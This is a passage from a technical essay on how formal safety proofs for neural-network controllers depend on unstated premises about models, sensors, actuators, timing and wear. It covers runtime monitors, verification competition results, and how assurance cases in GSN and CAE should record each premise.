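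The checks are only as suitable as the model behind them. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, remarks that renaming a file from "bouncing-ball" to "car" and proving it again wouldn't make any car safer. His proof about the ball shows that it never rises above its starting height, but assumes that it loses no speed when it bounces. Every real ball does lose speed, so it violates a monitor built from that model, even though the proof's conclusion is true of real balls. Engineers therefore need a model loose enough to include the machine's real behavior, or the monitor will raise alarms constantly.

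### A simulator that didn't fit the proof

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) encountered a similar problem in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, where they studied a car with a neural controller on a single-lane highway, using the written specification and simulator of a published case study. They proved that, on a trip of any length, the car never hits the one in front if it keeps enough distance to stop safely even when both cars brake. The proof allows the reaction time and braking power to vary within limits.

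They then used ModelPlex to build a shield, which picks the action the network ranks highest among those that pass the check. Such a shield normally acts only when the surroundings behave as the model describes. In early experiments, the simulator diverged from the proved model so much that this condition would have switched the shield off in most situations. They therefore relaxed the full model monitor and checked only whether the car was in a state from which the proof guarantees it can stay safe. Even then, they had to loosen the speed limits in the check because the simulator occasionally produced speeds outside the specified range.

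Some of the differences were large. In the networks supplied with the case study, the "brake" action lowered a target speed by 5, so a car moving at 10 with a target of 20 would speed up to 15 when it "braked". Prebet and colleagues trained a new network that controlled acceleration directly. This network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs when the car in front braked hard and the car it controlled had only its minimum braking power. There were no crashes with either the shield or a monitor that replaced unsafe actions with braking.

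They write that the crashes are provably avoided. This is true for cars that move as the model describes, but the simulated cars didn't always move that way. With the relaxed check, the absence of crashes in the simulator is a very good test result, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

A second network, trained with more emergency braking, had no crashes in 1,000 test runs. But a verifier found 11,059 regions of unsafe behaviour, and simulations started from those regions produced 4,852 crashes with ordinary traffic. In 181 of these, the car would have crashed even with maximum braking, which the proof rules out. Those 181 crashes came from the simulator's coarse time steps and disappeared with finer ones.

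Prebet and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the simulator, but note that in other projects the error may be in the model. If a simulator built for the same case study can differ this much from the specification, a monitor on a real road has to handle differences at least as large.

### What a monitor can detect in time

Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, distinguish between bad commands and bad models. A monitor can discard a bad command before it reaches the motors. But it can detect a departure from the model only after the plant has moved, and "there is no way of reverting time and trying something else". Their theorem about recovering from such a departure requires the fallback to act as soon as the departure begins.

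A monitor that checks only for the danger itself therefore reacts too late. A car moving at 30 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 90 metres to stop, so an alarm that sounds when the gap drops below 1 metre leaves too little room. The monitor has to check a stricter condition, so that it triggers while the fallback can still succeed. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor that verifies a neural certificate, such as a learned Lyapunov function, over a lookahead horizon during operation. Looking ahead requires a model of the plant, so premise 2 still has to hold.

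Sensor error can hide slow changes. Suppose a monitor checks whether another aircraft is flying at a constant speed, using a sensor accurate to within 0.1. Two readings up to 0.2 apart could then come from the same true speed, so readings of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.70 pass if the monitor compares only neighbouring pairs. But no single speed fits all three, because the first two together place it between 0.45 and 0.55 and the third places it between 0.60 and 0.80. Mitsch and Platzer detect such drift by keeping track of the range of values that fits all the readings so far.

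The same idea works for the vehicle. At each step, a monitor can compute the difference between the actual reading and the surrogate's prediction. If every premise holds, this difference is at most 0.109 metres, of which sensor error accounts for 0.10. Doubling the model error raises the maximum only to 0.114, so a single step will rarely reveal the change.

Adding up the differences over n steps works better. The sensor errors at the intermediate steps cancel, so sensor error still contributes at most 0.10 metres in total, while the motor and model together contribute at most 0.009n metres. Suppose the model error is really 0.010 metres per step, the motor error is at its limit, both errors are towards the wall, and the sensor error is steady. The sum then grows by 0.014 metres per step and exceeds 0.10 + 0.009n at the 21st step, after 4.2 seconds. The bound on the distance drops below 0.8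 metres only after 9 seconds, so there is time to stop.

No such check can detect a constant sensor error. Suppose the sensor always reads 0.10 metres too high, twice the permitted error. This error contributes 0.10 metres and raises the total to 0.22, as the doubled model error did. But if the motor and the surrogate are accurate, the readings match the surrogate's prediction exactly. The vehicle comes to rest at 0.90 metres with a reading of 1.00, and the monitor never raises an alarm. Mitsch and Platzer state openly that their theorems assume the sensors stay within their specified error. Detecting the offset requires a second instrument or a marker at a known distance.

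*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the general point that a monitor's validity depends on how physical states become observable to it. A monitor, like the unsafe set, misses any hazard that its variables don't describe.

Even a prompt alarm doesn't help if the fallback fails for the same reason as the premise. For example, rain that makes the wheels slip also lengthens the braking distance. Bohrer and colleagues list working brakes among the assumptions about the environment, and if the brakes fail, a monitor that responds by braking doesn't help.

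### Wear, repair, retraining and updates

Premise 7 (persistence) has no line in the vehicle's budget, but it determines how long the other lines remain valid.

For gradual wear, engineers can use the unused margin to set an inspection schedule. The vehicle has 0.03 metres to spare, so its model error can grow from 0.005 to 0.008 metres per step before it uses up the budget. If wear adds at most 0.0005 metres per step each month, the margin will last at least six months, and the engineers should measure the error again well before then. They need evidence for the rate of wear, which may itself depend on load or temperature. A schedule doesn't protect against a part that breaks suddenly, and a monitor helps most in that case.

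A repair can change a machine abruptly while the machine still appears to work normally. If a technician remounts the distance sensor 0.05 metres further back, every reading becomes 0.05 metres too high. Added to the existing error, this can produce the constant 0.10-metre offset that comparing readings with predictions would not reveal. A simple test after the repair, with the vehicle parked at a measured distance, would detect the offset.

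*Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) shows how the effect of a sensor upgrade can depend on the way software reads its input. The example program calculates distance travelled from a stream of times, latitudes and longitudes. If a new sensor also sent altitudes, a version of the program that reads one number at a time would treat the altitude as the next time and the next time as a latitude, and range checks would probably raise repeated alarms. A version that reads whole lines would ignore the altitude and work correctly.

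But if a change removes the line breaks instead, the second version reads only the first point and calculates a wrong distance without raising an alarm, while the first version is unaffected. So whether a monitor catches a change depends on details of the code that perhaps nobody considered when choosing the new part.

Retraining replaces part of the argument itself, and different changes require different work:

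| Change | What engineers have to redo |
|---|---|
| Worn motor, brakes or tyres | Measure the model and actuator errors |
| Repaired or replaced sensor | Measure the sensor error, including any constant offset |
| Retrained controller | Repeat the surrogate proof, check that the tests cover its commands, and collect new calibration runs if the evidence is conformal |
| Retrained surrogate | Measure its error and repeat the proof |
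| New compiler, library or processor | Bound the rounding error and measure the delays |

A retrained controller may pass the surrogate proof and still invalidate the old measurements, as new controller settings did on Liu and colleagues' robot arm. If a controller keeps learning during operation, engineers would have to repeat these checks after every change, so in practice they have to freeze it between assessments or put a verified monitor around it.

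Comparing software files is reliable only if the comparison covers everything that affects the result. The controller's weights can be identical even though a new library adds numbers in a different order or a new driver delivers commands 10 milliseconds later. At 0.3 metres per second, that delay lets the vehicle move another 3 millimetres before it responds, which is within the spare margin. At 1.5 metres per second, early in the run, the delay adds 15 millimetres in one step, three times the allowance for model error, although the wall is still more than 3 metres away.

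## Which premises published work leaves unstated

Engineers applying a published proof to their own machine need to know which premises the proof covers and which they must establish themselves. Five works from 2025 and 2026 differ in how much they cover. Shen and Chou, who built DiffReach, plan with a neural network as the plant model. Sasaki and colleagues report on the latest competition for neural control loops, Lin and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated state, and Akinwande and colleagues analyse the controller and the equations together. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) includes no neural network and serves as a comparison. Its controller chooses each command by running a few steps of gradient descent on a cost function.

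The marks in the table describe the problem each work defines, because its theorems are about that problem. "Modelled" means that the proof allows for the relevant error, and "partly" means that it covers some of the premise. "Assumed" means that the work states the premise as a condition, and "limitation" means that the work names it as a gap. "Absent" means that the problem definition omits the premise, although the work may discuss it elsewhere.

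| Premise | Shen and Chou | Sasaki and colleagues | Le and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Akinwande and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Specification | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| 2. Model | Limitation | Partly | Assumed | Modelled | Modelled |
| 3. Sensing | Partly | Absent | Absent | Modelled | Absent |
| 4. Actuation | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
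| 5. Timing | Partly | Partly | Assumed | Absent | Absent |
| 6. Computation | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| 7. Persistence | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

This is a small, hand-picked sample with only one neural plant model, so it can't show how common each omission is.

All five take the unsafe set as given, and none addresses whether the plant will change. The competition guards against change in the verifiers by having each team submit its tool in a software container, so that anyone can repeat the results. But it has no physical plant whose wear anyone could track.

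The model premise gets more attention than one might expect. Shen and Chou state in one sentence that their guarantees concern the learned dynamics, and *Stochastic World Models* has a similar sentence about its learned camera. Authors who start from equations often say less about it. Le and colleagues assume a "known state evolution function". Only one of the 12 competition benchmarks, a simple car called Unicycle, has an error term in its equations of motion.

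Lin et al. and Akinwande et al. include a general disturbance, which could also cover motor errors, but somebody has to decide how large it is and what it must cover. Akinwande et al. compute the next state as the current state plus its rate of change times the time step. For a car accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, with steps of 0.1 seconds, this formula misses 1 centimetre of movement per step. If the disturbance set was chosen to cover only wind, the proof doesn't cover that error.

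The "partly" marks for actuation have different reasons behind them. Shen and Chou limit the commands that the planner may choose, and Le and colleagues model motors that saturate, but neither allows for a motor missing its command by some amount. For computation, the methods aim to be sound in exact arithmetic, so they don't cover rounding or the deployed code. Le and colleagues go further by verifying the five or eight gradient steps that the computer would run, rather than assuming that it finds the best command. However, their model keeps the plant still while the computer takes those steps.

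Other researchers have modelled most of the missing premises separately. Waite and colleagues bound perception errors, Teuber and colleagues allow for errors in readings and commands as well as varying control periods, and Bohrer and colleagues carry a proof down to machine code. An engineer would have to combine these methods, each of which relies on its own kind of model.

### Where an unstated premise changes the verdict

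The competition reports contain several cases in which the answer depends on something that a reader of the results table could easily miss.

In the VerticalCAS benchmark, neural networks advise a pilot how to avoid another aircraft. Every second, the pilot follows the advice by choosing one of up to three accelerations. The specification requires the aircraft to stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten steps, whatever the pilot chooses. Some tools can't handle all the choices, so the organisers let them assume that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always the one that brings the aircraft closer together. If the pilot's aircraft starts by descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach prove the system safe under the middle strategy and find a violation under the other. JuliaReach analysed only the middle strategy, so its results for this starting speed include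 a success but not the violation.

Even a proof for the pessimistic strategy doesn't establish that the specification holds. The strategy picks the worst acceleration for the next second, but a different choice now could lead to worse advice later. Ten decisions with three options each allow up to 59,049 sequences, and the reported proofs cover at most two strategies for each starting speed.

The result on the Single Pendulum benchmark depends on how often the controller updates. Three tools prove that the pendulum stays within the required angles between 0.5 and 1 second if the controller updates every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously, and in a simulation of that case from one corner of the starting set, the pendulum doesn't reach the safe range in time. A faster computer might therefore make this controller fail, although engineers usually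 regard a faster reaction as an improvement.

The other disagreement that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues trace to timing, on the Attitude Control benchmark, may not exist. In both years' reports, the table lists immrax as having refuted the property, while the text says it verified the benchmark. The specification is also confusing, because it requires the system to avoid an unsafe set and then adds that the aim is to show that this requirement does not hold. All the other tools with a result on this benchmark proved that the system avoids the set.

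The description of VerticalCAS has similar slips. It gives the advised climb rates as 1,500 feet per second, which is faster than sound, so the intended unit is presumably feet per minute. The text also says that the time until the aircraft meet decreases by one each second, while the equation increases it. The code may well be right, but anyone who implemented the written description would verify a different system.

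An error term can be ambiguous too. The Unicycle benchmark adds an error of up to 0.0001 to the car's acceleration, without specifying whether it can change during a run. JuliaReach treats it as an unknown constant, so its proof doesn't cover an error that varies. This hardly matters for such a small error, but treating gusts of wind as constant could matter a great deal.

The starting set is part of premise 1, and a proof may succeed only after that set has been made much smaller. CORA verified the CartPole benchmark after reducing the range of each of the four starting variables to 40% of its original width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original volume. The results table marks this result with a tick and an asterisk. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor benchmark for starting ranges a hundredth of the required width, and its table shows a question mark. Both reports explain the reduction in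 the text, but a reader who counts ticks would include CORA's partial result and leave out JuliaReach's.

Le and colleagues' starting sets are smaller still. Their simulated quadcopter starts within a hundredth of a millimetre of a given point, with no rotation and no velocity. Computing its reachable sets for five seconds of flight took about 70 minutes. Their other example, a cart, starts within a range a tenth of a millimetre wide, at an exact angle, and the computation took almost five and a half hours. Nobody could place a real drone that precisely, so very little about any actual flight follows from the result. It does show that the method can follow gradient descent through 50 control periods, which, as far as Le and colleagues know, nobody had done before.

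### Titles, abstracts and the word "certified"

Some titles state precisely what the theorem covers. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024), for example, specifies that the controller is safe for the network. The title of Le and colleagues' paper refers to "autonomous systems" and "optimal controllers", but the experiments concern two sets of equations and controllers that stop after a few steps towards the optimum. The abstract qualifies this by describing the work as a "first step".

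In Shen and Chou's paper, certified training means adding a penalty for large reachable sets to the usual penalty for wrong predictions. This makes the network easier to verify, but not necessarily more accurate. The phrase "Certified neural dynamics" in the paper's title is easier to misread, because it suggests that someone has certified that the network matches the machine. A network that always predicted the same next state would have reachable sets of zero size, and only the prediction penalty keeps training from moving toward such a network. Shen and Chou report that certified training made predictions slightly worse. An engineer therefore gets smaller sets but may have to add a larger e, and should check whether the smaller sets make up for it.

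They do present some evidence on how well the sets match the plant. From each of 1,000 starting sets, they ran 64 sampled states through what they call the true dynamics. The certified networks' sets were much closer in size to the sampled ones than ordinary networks' sets were. Similar size doesn't show that the computed sets contain the true states, since two boxes of the same volume can lie in different places. Their plots are more relevant because they show sampled and computed states overlapping closely, but they cover only a few examples.

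The abstract also lists "hardware" among the evaluations and mentions certified sets in the same sentence. A hurried reader could conclude that the certificate covers the robot arm, but that claim doesn't appear in the body of the paper.

Lin and colleagues describe their fixed limits on sensing error as "without loss of generality". This is mathematically true, but engineers still have to find the limits.

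### Why the premises go missing

The most obvious explanation is that the benchmarks come with a plant model. For convenience, the competition's organisers distribute the plants as short programs from which each team can extract the equations, so nobody has to ask where the equations came from. For some benchmarks the question would make no sense. The airplane, for example, has a mass of 1, three moments of inertia of 1 and gravity of 1. No such aircraft exists, so the model can't be checked against measurements.

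Modelling more premises also makes the results look worse. Every allowance for error widens the computed sets, and the tools are already near their limits without any. CROWN-Reach had to split the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour to verify five seconds of flight. A team that added realistic sensor errors would probably see some of its results change from "verified" to "unknown", while competitors that left those errors out kept theirs. This may be the strongest incentive not to model more premises, though none of these papers gives it as a reason.

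Page limits probably explain less. They can explain why a paper doesn't argue for a premise. Akinwande and colleagues moved their proofs to an appendix for lack of space, and would surely have moved an argument about motors there too. But page limits hardly explain why a paper doesn't mention a premise at all, since a mention can be as short as Shen and Chou's eight-word caveat about the learned dynamics.

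Division of labour is another likely reason. Most of the evidence for premises 3 and 4 has to come from people whose job is to calibrate sensors or test motors. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, names four communities whose ideas AI safety needs: researchers on human-AI interaction, learning theory, foundation models and formal methods. The workshop grew out of a programme whose investigators mostly come from control theory, cyber-physical systems and formal methods. Neither list includes the people who calibrate and test hardware, although some researchers in cyber-physical systems do such work.

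The workshop's participants warned that imprecise model assumptions can lead to failures, and that "making these assumptions explicit is crucial". They criticised verification for often assuming static, unrealistic environments, but they also worried that allowing for every worst case could make a system so cautious that it becomes less safe. For example, a car that brakes for every conceivable sensor error might get hit from behind. This is a reason to choose the allowances carefully, which requires writing them down first.

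### The case for leaving them out

A methods paper doesn't have to argue that any particular machine is safe. Its theorem is useful because it holds for any plant that fits the definition, and its writers can't know which sensors or motors a later user will have. If every reachability paper had to include hardware tests, far fewer people could work on the subject. Sasaki and colleagues also state that their purpose is to survey existing tools, and the competition has made those tools much easier to compare.

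This defence seems to excuse authors from gathering evidence for a premise, but not from stating it. They needn't measure a motor's error, for example, but they know whether their proof allows for one, and a reader may need hours to work that out from the definitions. The competition's organisers are moving towards such disclosure for practical reasons. They now describe specifications in a plain text file and are considering a standard format that would record the starting set, the property, the control period and the connection between controller and plant. Such a file would have made the confusion over Attitude Control obvious at once. It would still need fields for sensor, motor and model errors, even if most of the entries were zero.

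### Bugs in verified software

Software engineering offers some evidence on where verified systems fail. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). Such systems coordinate several computers, for example to keep copies of the same data consistent. By reading and testing the code, they found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results to users, and others undermined the verification itself. The bugs came from violated assumptions, mostly at the interface between verified and unverified components.

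The location of the bugs is partly a sign that the proofs worked, because if verification removes the bugs from one part of a system, the remaining ones will be in the other parts. Engineers can also use the location to decide where to look for bugs. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool aimed at those interfaces, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

Control loops have failed in similar places, such as the lidar model for Ivanov and colleagues' racing cars, the motor in Teuber and colleagues' corridor rule and the "brake" action in Prebet and colleagues' highway study. These are only the cases researchers happened to investigate, so they don't show how often such failures occur. But manufacturers document in detail the behaviour of the computers that a distributed system runs on. No such documentation exists for the tyres, gears and floors that a neural surrogate stands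 in for, so its interface with the unverified world is larger.

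## How an assurance case should record the premises

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. A surrogate proof can be one piece of the evidence, and how engineers connect it to the rest of the case determines whether a reader can find the seven premises, or even learn that they exist.

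Two notations are widely used. One is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines it as a diagram with six main kinds of element. The examples here concern the vehicle approaching a wall.

| Element | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
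| Goal | A claim | The vehicle stays at least 0.8 m from the wall |
| Strategy | How lower claims support a higher one | Argument over each source of error |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | Test report 14, section 3 |
| Context | A definition or a limit on scope | "Lane 2" means the area on drawing 5 |
| Assumption | A statement that the authors deliberately leave unsupported | Site staff keep the floor dry |
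| Justification | The reason for a choice | Why this list of errors is the right one to use |

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), developed by the company Adelard, links claims to evidence through argument nodes, each of which explains one step. Rushby (2015) explains in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that the CAE notation differs from Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) mainly in the shapes of its boxes and the direction of its arrows. CAE's users put more effort into justifying each step, while GSN's users rely more on the overall structure. The hard part of a surrogate argument is the single step from the network to the machine, which needs the long explanation that CAE encourages.

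### "Verified by tool X"

In the shortest possible safety case, the solution "Verified by tool X" sits directly under the goal "The vehicle is safe". GSN allows this structure, so a program that checks only the diagram's syntax will accept it.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group calls such gaps "leaps of faith". In one of its examples, the claim that a factory press is acceptably safe is supported only by a cage around the motor and belts. Readers can't see why the cage is enough, and it doesn't protect an operator whose hands are under the plunger. The case for the vehicle has a larger gap because the surrogate isn't part of the vehicle, whereas the cage is part of the press.

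The group recommends that the goal directly above a piece of evidence state only what that evidence shows. Here, the goal would be a claim about computed sets, with version numbers for the tool and both networks. Once engineers have written this claim down, they can easily see that it needs further premises to support "The vehicle is safe".

### A better structure

Suppose the 0.8 metres next to the wall is a walkway. The main claim could then be:

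> Between 1 January and 31 March 2027, vehicle 7, running controller 12 in lane 2, does not hit anyone on the walkway.

This rests on the result about the surrogate and on one claim for each premise:

- Surrogate result: for starts between 3 and 4 metres from the wall, and errors within the limits in claims 2 to 4, no computed set for controller 12 and surrogate 4 comes within 0.84 metres of the wall.
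- Claim 1, specification: people on the walkway stay within 0.8 metres of the wall, and operators start every run at rest, between 3 and 4 metres from it.
- Claim 2, model: the vehicle ends each control period within 0.0065 metres of the surrogate's prediction.
- Claim 3, sensing: each reading is within 0.05 metres of the true distance.
- Claim 4, actuation: the applied speed is within 0.02 metres per second of the commanded one.
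- Claim 5, timing: a new command takes effect every 0.2 seconds, and near the wall the vehicle gets at most 0.03 metres closer between samples than the samples show.
- Claim 6, computation: the sets are correct despite rounding, they stay inside the region that claim 2 covers, and the installed program computes the same commands as controller 12 in the proof.
- Claim 7, persistence: until 31 March, nothing changes that would make claims 1 to 6 false.

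The argument node records why these claims are sufficient. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, describe a more rigorous form of CAE with only five kinds of argument step. One of them, substitution, fits this case well. It goes from a property of one model to a related property of another, provided certain side-claims hold. Here the first model is the pair of networks, the second is a description of the vehicle in its lane, and most of the side-claims are premises.

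Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend keeping general theories outside the argument. Engineers would cite the inclusion theorem in the case and argue only that it applies to this vehicle. Experts could then review the theorem once, and engineers could reuse it, with its list of side-claims, for many machines. Having the list would make it harder to forget a side-claim on a new project.

### A record for each premise

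An assurance case should record each premise in seven fields rather than as a one-line claim: the exact statement with its units, the region it covers, how long it is valid, the evidence for it, the ways it could be false, who or what checks it in operation, and what happens if it fails. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) calls for a similar record for a whole robot, including a list of the changes and observations that require restriction or revalidation.

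Here are two records for the vehicle, with invented test results.

| Field | Model error | Sensing |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | After each 0.2 s period, the distance to the wall is within 0.0065 m of surrogate 4's prediction from the true distance and the applied speed | Whenever the controller acts, its reading is within 0.05 m of the true distance to the wall |
| Region | Distances of 0.8 to 4 m; speeds from 0.12 m/s in reverse to 1.55 m/s forwards; dry, level floor; load up to 20 kg | Distances of 0.8 to 4 m; the same speeds; matt wall; no dust or fog |
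| Valid | 1 January to 31 March 2027, or until someone changes the tyres, motor or surrogate | The same dates, or until someone moves or replaces the sensor |
| Evidence | Largest error at the test points, 0.004 m; allowance for points in between, 0.001 m, from a limit on acceleration; allowance for wear, 0.0015 m | Largest error when parked, 0.03 m; readings up to 10 ms old add 0.016 m at top speed |
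| Could be false if | The floor is wet or sloping; the load is heavier; tyres wear faster than expected; the tests missed the worst point | A repair shifts the sensor; a shiny object returns no signal; something blocks the beam |
| Check in operation | A program adds up the differences between readings and predictions | The operator parks at a 1 m mark before each shift and compares; a program looks for sudden jumps |
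| If it fails | Stop the vehicle, withdraw the main claim and repeat the tests | Stop the vehicle, realign the sensor and review every run since the last successful check |

Filling in the dates changes the model bound. The tests support an error of 0.005 metres today, but wear may add 0.0005 metres a month, so a claim that lasts three months needs a bound of 0.0065 metres. The total loss of margin rises from 0.17 to 0.185 metres, which is still below the 0.20 available. The looser bound also delays the monitor's alarm. In the earlier example of a true error of 0.010 metres per step, the alarm comes after 5.8 seconds instead of 4.2, which still leaves time to stop.

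The evidence field should also name the measuring instruments. If engineers measured the model error with the vehicle's own distance sensor, the test would miss a constant offset, just as the run-time monitor does. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group similarly warns that two kinds of evidence can look independent when both start from the same flawed model, so that a single mistake can undermine both.

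The system can still be safe when a recorded claim is false. If a later test finds an error of 0.007 metres, claim 2 is false as written, but the vehicle still has enough margin because the budget allows up to 0.008. Engineers can then revise the claim to match the evidence and work upwards, checking every claim that depended on it, as the group advises when evidence falls short. If the error is 0.009 metres, it exceeds the budget, and the main claim must be withdrawn until someone changes the controller or the walkway.

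The top claim needs an end date too. In a worked example for a company called RobotCorp, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) limits this claim to a three-month window, which also covers updates to the system.

### When an assumption is acceptable

The GSN standard defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", so a diagram shows a gap when a claim lacks support but not when an assumption does.

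Labelling a premise as an assumption rather than a claim makes little logical difference. Rushby points out that a claim needs all its supporting claims to be true, whatever people call them. If the sensing limit is false, the argument fails whether the diagram shows that limit in an oval or a rectangle. But the label can affect the result of an assessment. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, describe how their software, Clarissa, assesses a case. It treats a claim with nothing under it as unsupported, which makes the main claim unsupported too, but it treats an assumption as true. Relabelling "the model error is at most 0.0065 metres" as an assumption could therefore complete the case without any test. The method requires a justification for every assumption, but people have to judge whether it is good enough.

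An assumption seems legitimate when the team writing the case can't reasonably provide the evidence and somebody else has accepted responsibility for the assumption. "Site staff keep the floor dry" qualifies if the site manager has agreed to it in writing. An assumption about the vehicle's model error doesn't, because the vehicle's engineers can measure that error. During development, an assumption can also stand in for evidence that is still to come, as long as nobody relies on it to deploy the machine.

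Context is easy to confuse with an assumption. If a case lists "dry floor" as context, its claim covers only dry floors, so a crash on a wet floor wouldn't refute it. "The floor will be dry" is an assumption, a prediction that can be wrong. A case that records only the context may be correct and still fail to protect anybody, because no one is responsible for keeping the floor dry.

### Separating the logic from the doubt

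In logic, people can check reasoning without knowing what it is about. Anyone who accepts A, and that A implies B, has to accept B. Rushby wants assurance cases to keep the reasoning separate from the subject matter in this way as far as possible. People can then check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and separately assess how much doubt there is about each premise.

A surrogate argument suits this approach unusually well, because the inclusion theorem settles most of the first question. Nearly all the remaining doubt is about the premises, so reviewers should focus on them. In earlier papers that Graydon surveys, Rushby suggested that reviewers could temporarily remove a premise and see where a machine-checked proof fails. This would be a good test here, because if the proof still succeeds without the sensing claim, the model must already include perfect sensing.

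Supporting claims can also depend on one another, which risks a circular argument. For example, the claim x/y > 3 makes sense only if y is not zero. Rushby avoids circularity by ordering the claims so that each relies only on earlier ones. For the vehicle, the model claim comes first and covers a fixed region. The computation claim, which uses the model error, comes later. The induction behind the inclusion theorem avoids circularity in the same way.

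Bloomfield and Rushby want an assurance case to leave no credible doubt that could change the decision to deploy. In their method, reviewers first check that the argument is sound. The steps inside the argument should work like a proof, while the steps from evidence to claims are premises that reviewers have to weigh. Probabilities can help with this weighing, but the method calculates a probability for the main claim only after reviewers have judged the argument sound, so a high probability can't make up for a missing premise.

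Second, developers look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some part of the case. Bloomfield and colleagues compare a defeater of an argument to a hazard in a system. Someone attaches the defeater to the suspect part of the diagram, and the main claim counts as unsupported until the developers have investigated it. Suppose a reviewer writes "The tests never drove the vehicle in reverse" next to claim 2. If this is true, the defeater is sustained, and the developers have to run more tests or change the claim. If the log shows tests in reverse, they can refute the defeater. In both cases they keep a note so that the next reviewer with the same worry can see what happened.

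A sustained defeater may also require a change to the machine. The defeater "A sheet of glass against the wall could make the sensor read 5 metres" is serious because the controller would respond by speeding up. Bloomfield and colleagues mention run-time monitors as a possible remedy. This vehicle could have one that stops it when the distance appears to jump.

Third, some doubts will remain. For example, no inspection can rule out a tyre bursting during a run. Developers estimate how likely such an event is and how much harm it would do, then decide whether to accept the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that somebody make this decision consciously and record it in the case.

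They also suspect that AI components may be impossible to justify after the fact, because these components lack a design that could give reasons to believe in their properties. A surrogate proof partly addresses this by providing a reason derived from the controller's weights, but that reason is no stronger than the evidence for claim 2.

### Does formality help?

Graydon doubts that formal assurance arguments are worthwhile. Graydon's survey covers 20 papers that propose formalising such arguments, for example by writing claims in symbolic logic or giving diagrams a strict syntax. None offers substantial evidence of a benefit, and Graydon credits only Rushby with openly acknowledging that the benefit is a hypothesis that needs testing.

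Part of Graydon's objection is that a proof checker can detect errors of form, such as using a conclusion as its own premise, but these are not the mistakes that safety arguments usually contain. Graydon cites an earlier review of three real safety arguments that found 45 fallacies, none of them strictly an error of form. The largest group, with 16, gave the wrong reasons for a claim, and another ten used language misleadingly. Graydon illustrates the problem with a short program that proves the Desert Bank is next to a river, using the premises that banks are next to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank.

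Writing "Verified by tool X" in an assurance case conflates two meanings of words such as "state", which mean one thing in the theorem and another in the safety claim. A proof checker would not detect the error if one symbol stood for both meanings.

Formality also has drawbacks. Managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors need to read the case, and many have never studied formal logic. If they misunderstand the case, formalisation could make the system less safe. Graydon proposes experiments to find out whether formalisation helps, such as timing reviewers with and without automatic checks and testing how well readers understand formal and informal versions.

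Graydon and Rushby disagree less than they may seem to, since Rushby also leaves people to judge the evidence. For surrogate arguments, a reasonable compromise is to formalise the inclusion theorem and the comparison of sets with regions, where the mathematics is easy to get wrong, and to write the premise records in plain language with units. The demand for evidence applies to premise records as well. Engineers who have to fill in the "could be false if" field seem likely to find more problems, but that is also a hypothesis.

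### Arguments that software writes

Two tools from November 2025 generate assurance arguments from verification results, which saves copying and keeps the argument up to date. They differ in how much they show about the model.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) presents PRISM2GSN, a tool built on PRISM, a program that computes the probabilities of events in a model with random transitions. The example models a robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot visits four places, uses some battery charge on each move, and has a fixed probability of straying into a forbidden zone. When an engineer saves the file of properties to check, the tool runs PRISM and writes a GSN argument. The top goal is that the model satisfies all the properties. Each property has its own goal below that, with the formula as context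 and PRISM's result as the solution.

The generated argument has no goal about whether the model fits the robot. For example, it can include the result that the emergency mode always brings the robot to a complete stop, but this result follows from a rule that sets the speed variable to 0, and the argument doesn't cover the brakes. The argument is correct about the model and would be misleading only if someone used it as direct support for the claim "The robot is safe". Developers can later add labels by hand to mark a goal as waiting for evidence or to link an assumption to a run-time monitor. Abeywickrama and colleagues leave the monitors themselves to future work.

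A related tool paper, *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026), lists the validity of its requirements and design models among the threats to its conclusions. To address this, it takes most of them from examples validated in earlier work. That is reasonable for testing a tool, but someone building a new robot has no such examples.

The tool in *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) splits a system into components and gives each one a contract, which states what the component guarantees and under what conditions. The evidence for a contract can be a machine-checked proof, a set of simulations, or an assumption. The tool combines the results and prints a tree showing each contract's conditions and type of evidence.

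In the main example, a car with automatic emergency braking has to stay more than 5 metres behind another car. The result is a probability of at least 94.59% that it does so, at 99.8% confidence. Simulating the whole system for the same eight hours gave only 91.55%. The gain comes from assuming that the radar and laser sensors are as accurate as their makers guarantee in good conditions. Those conditions hold in 35% of the simulated scenes, so the tool could run all its simulations on the other 65%.

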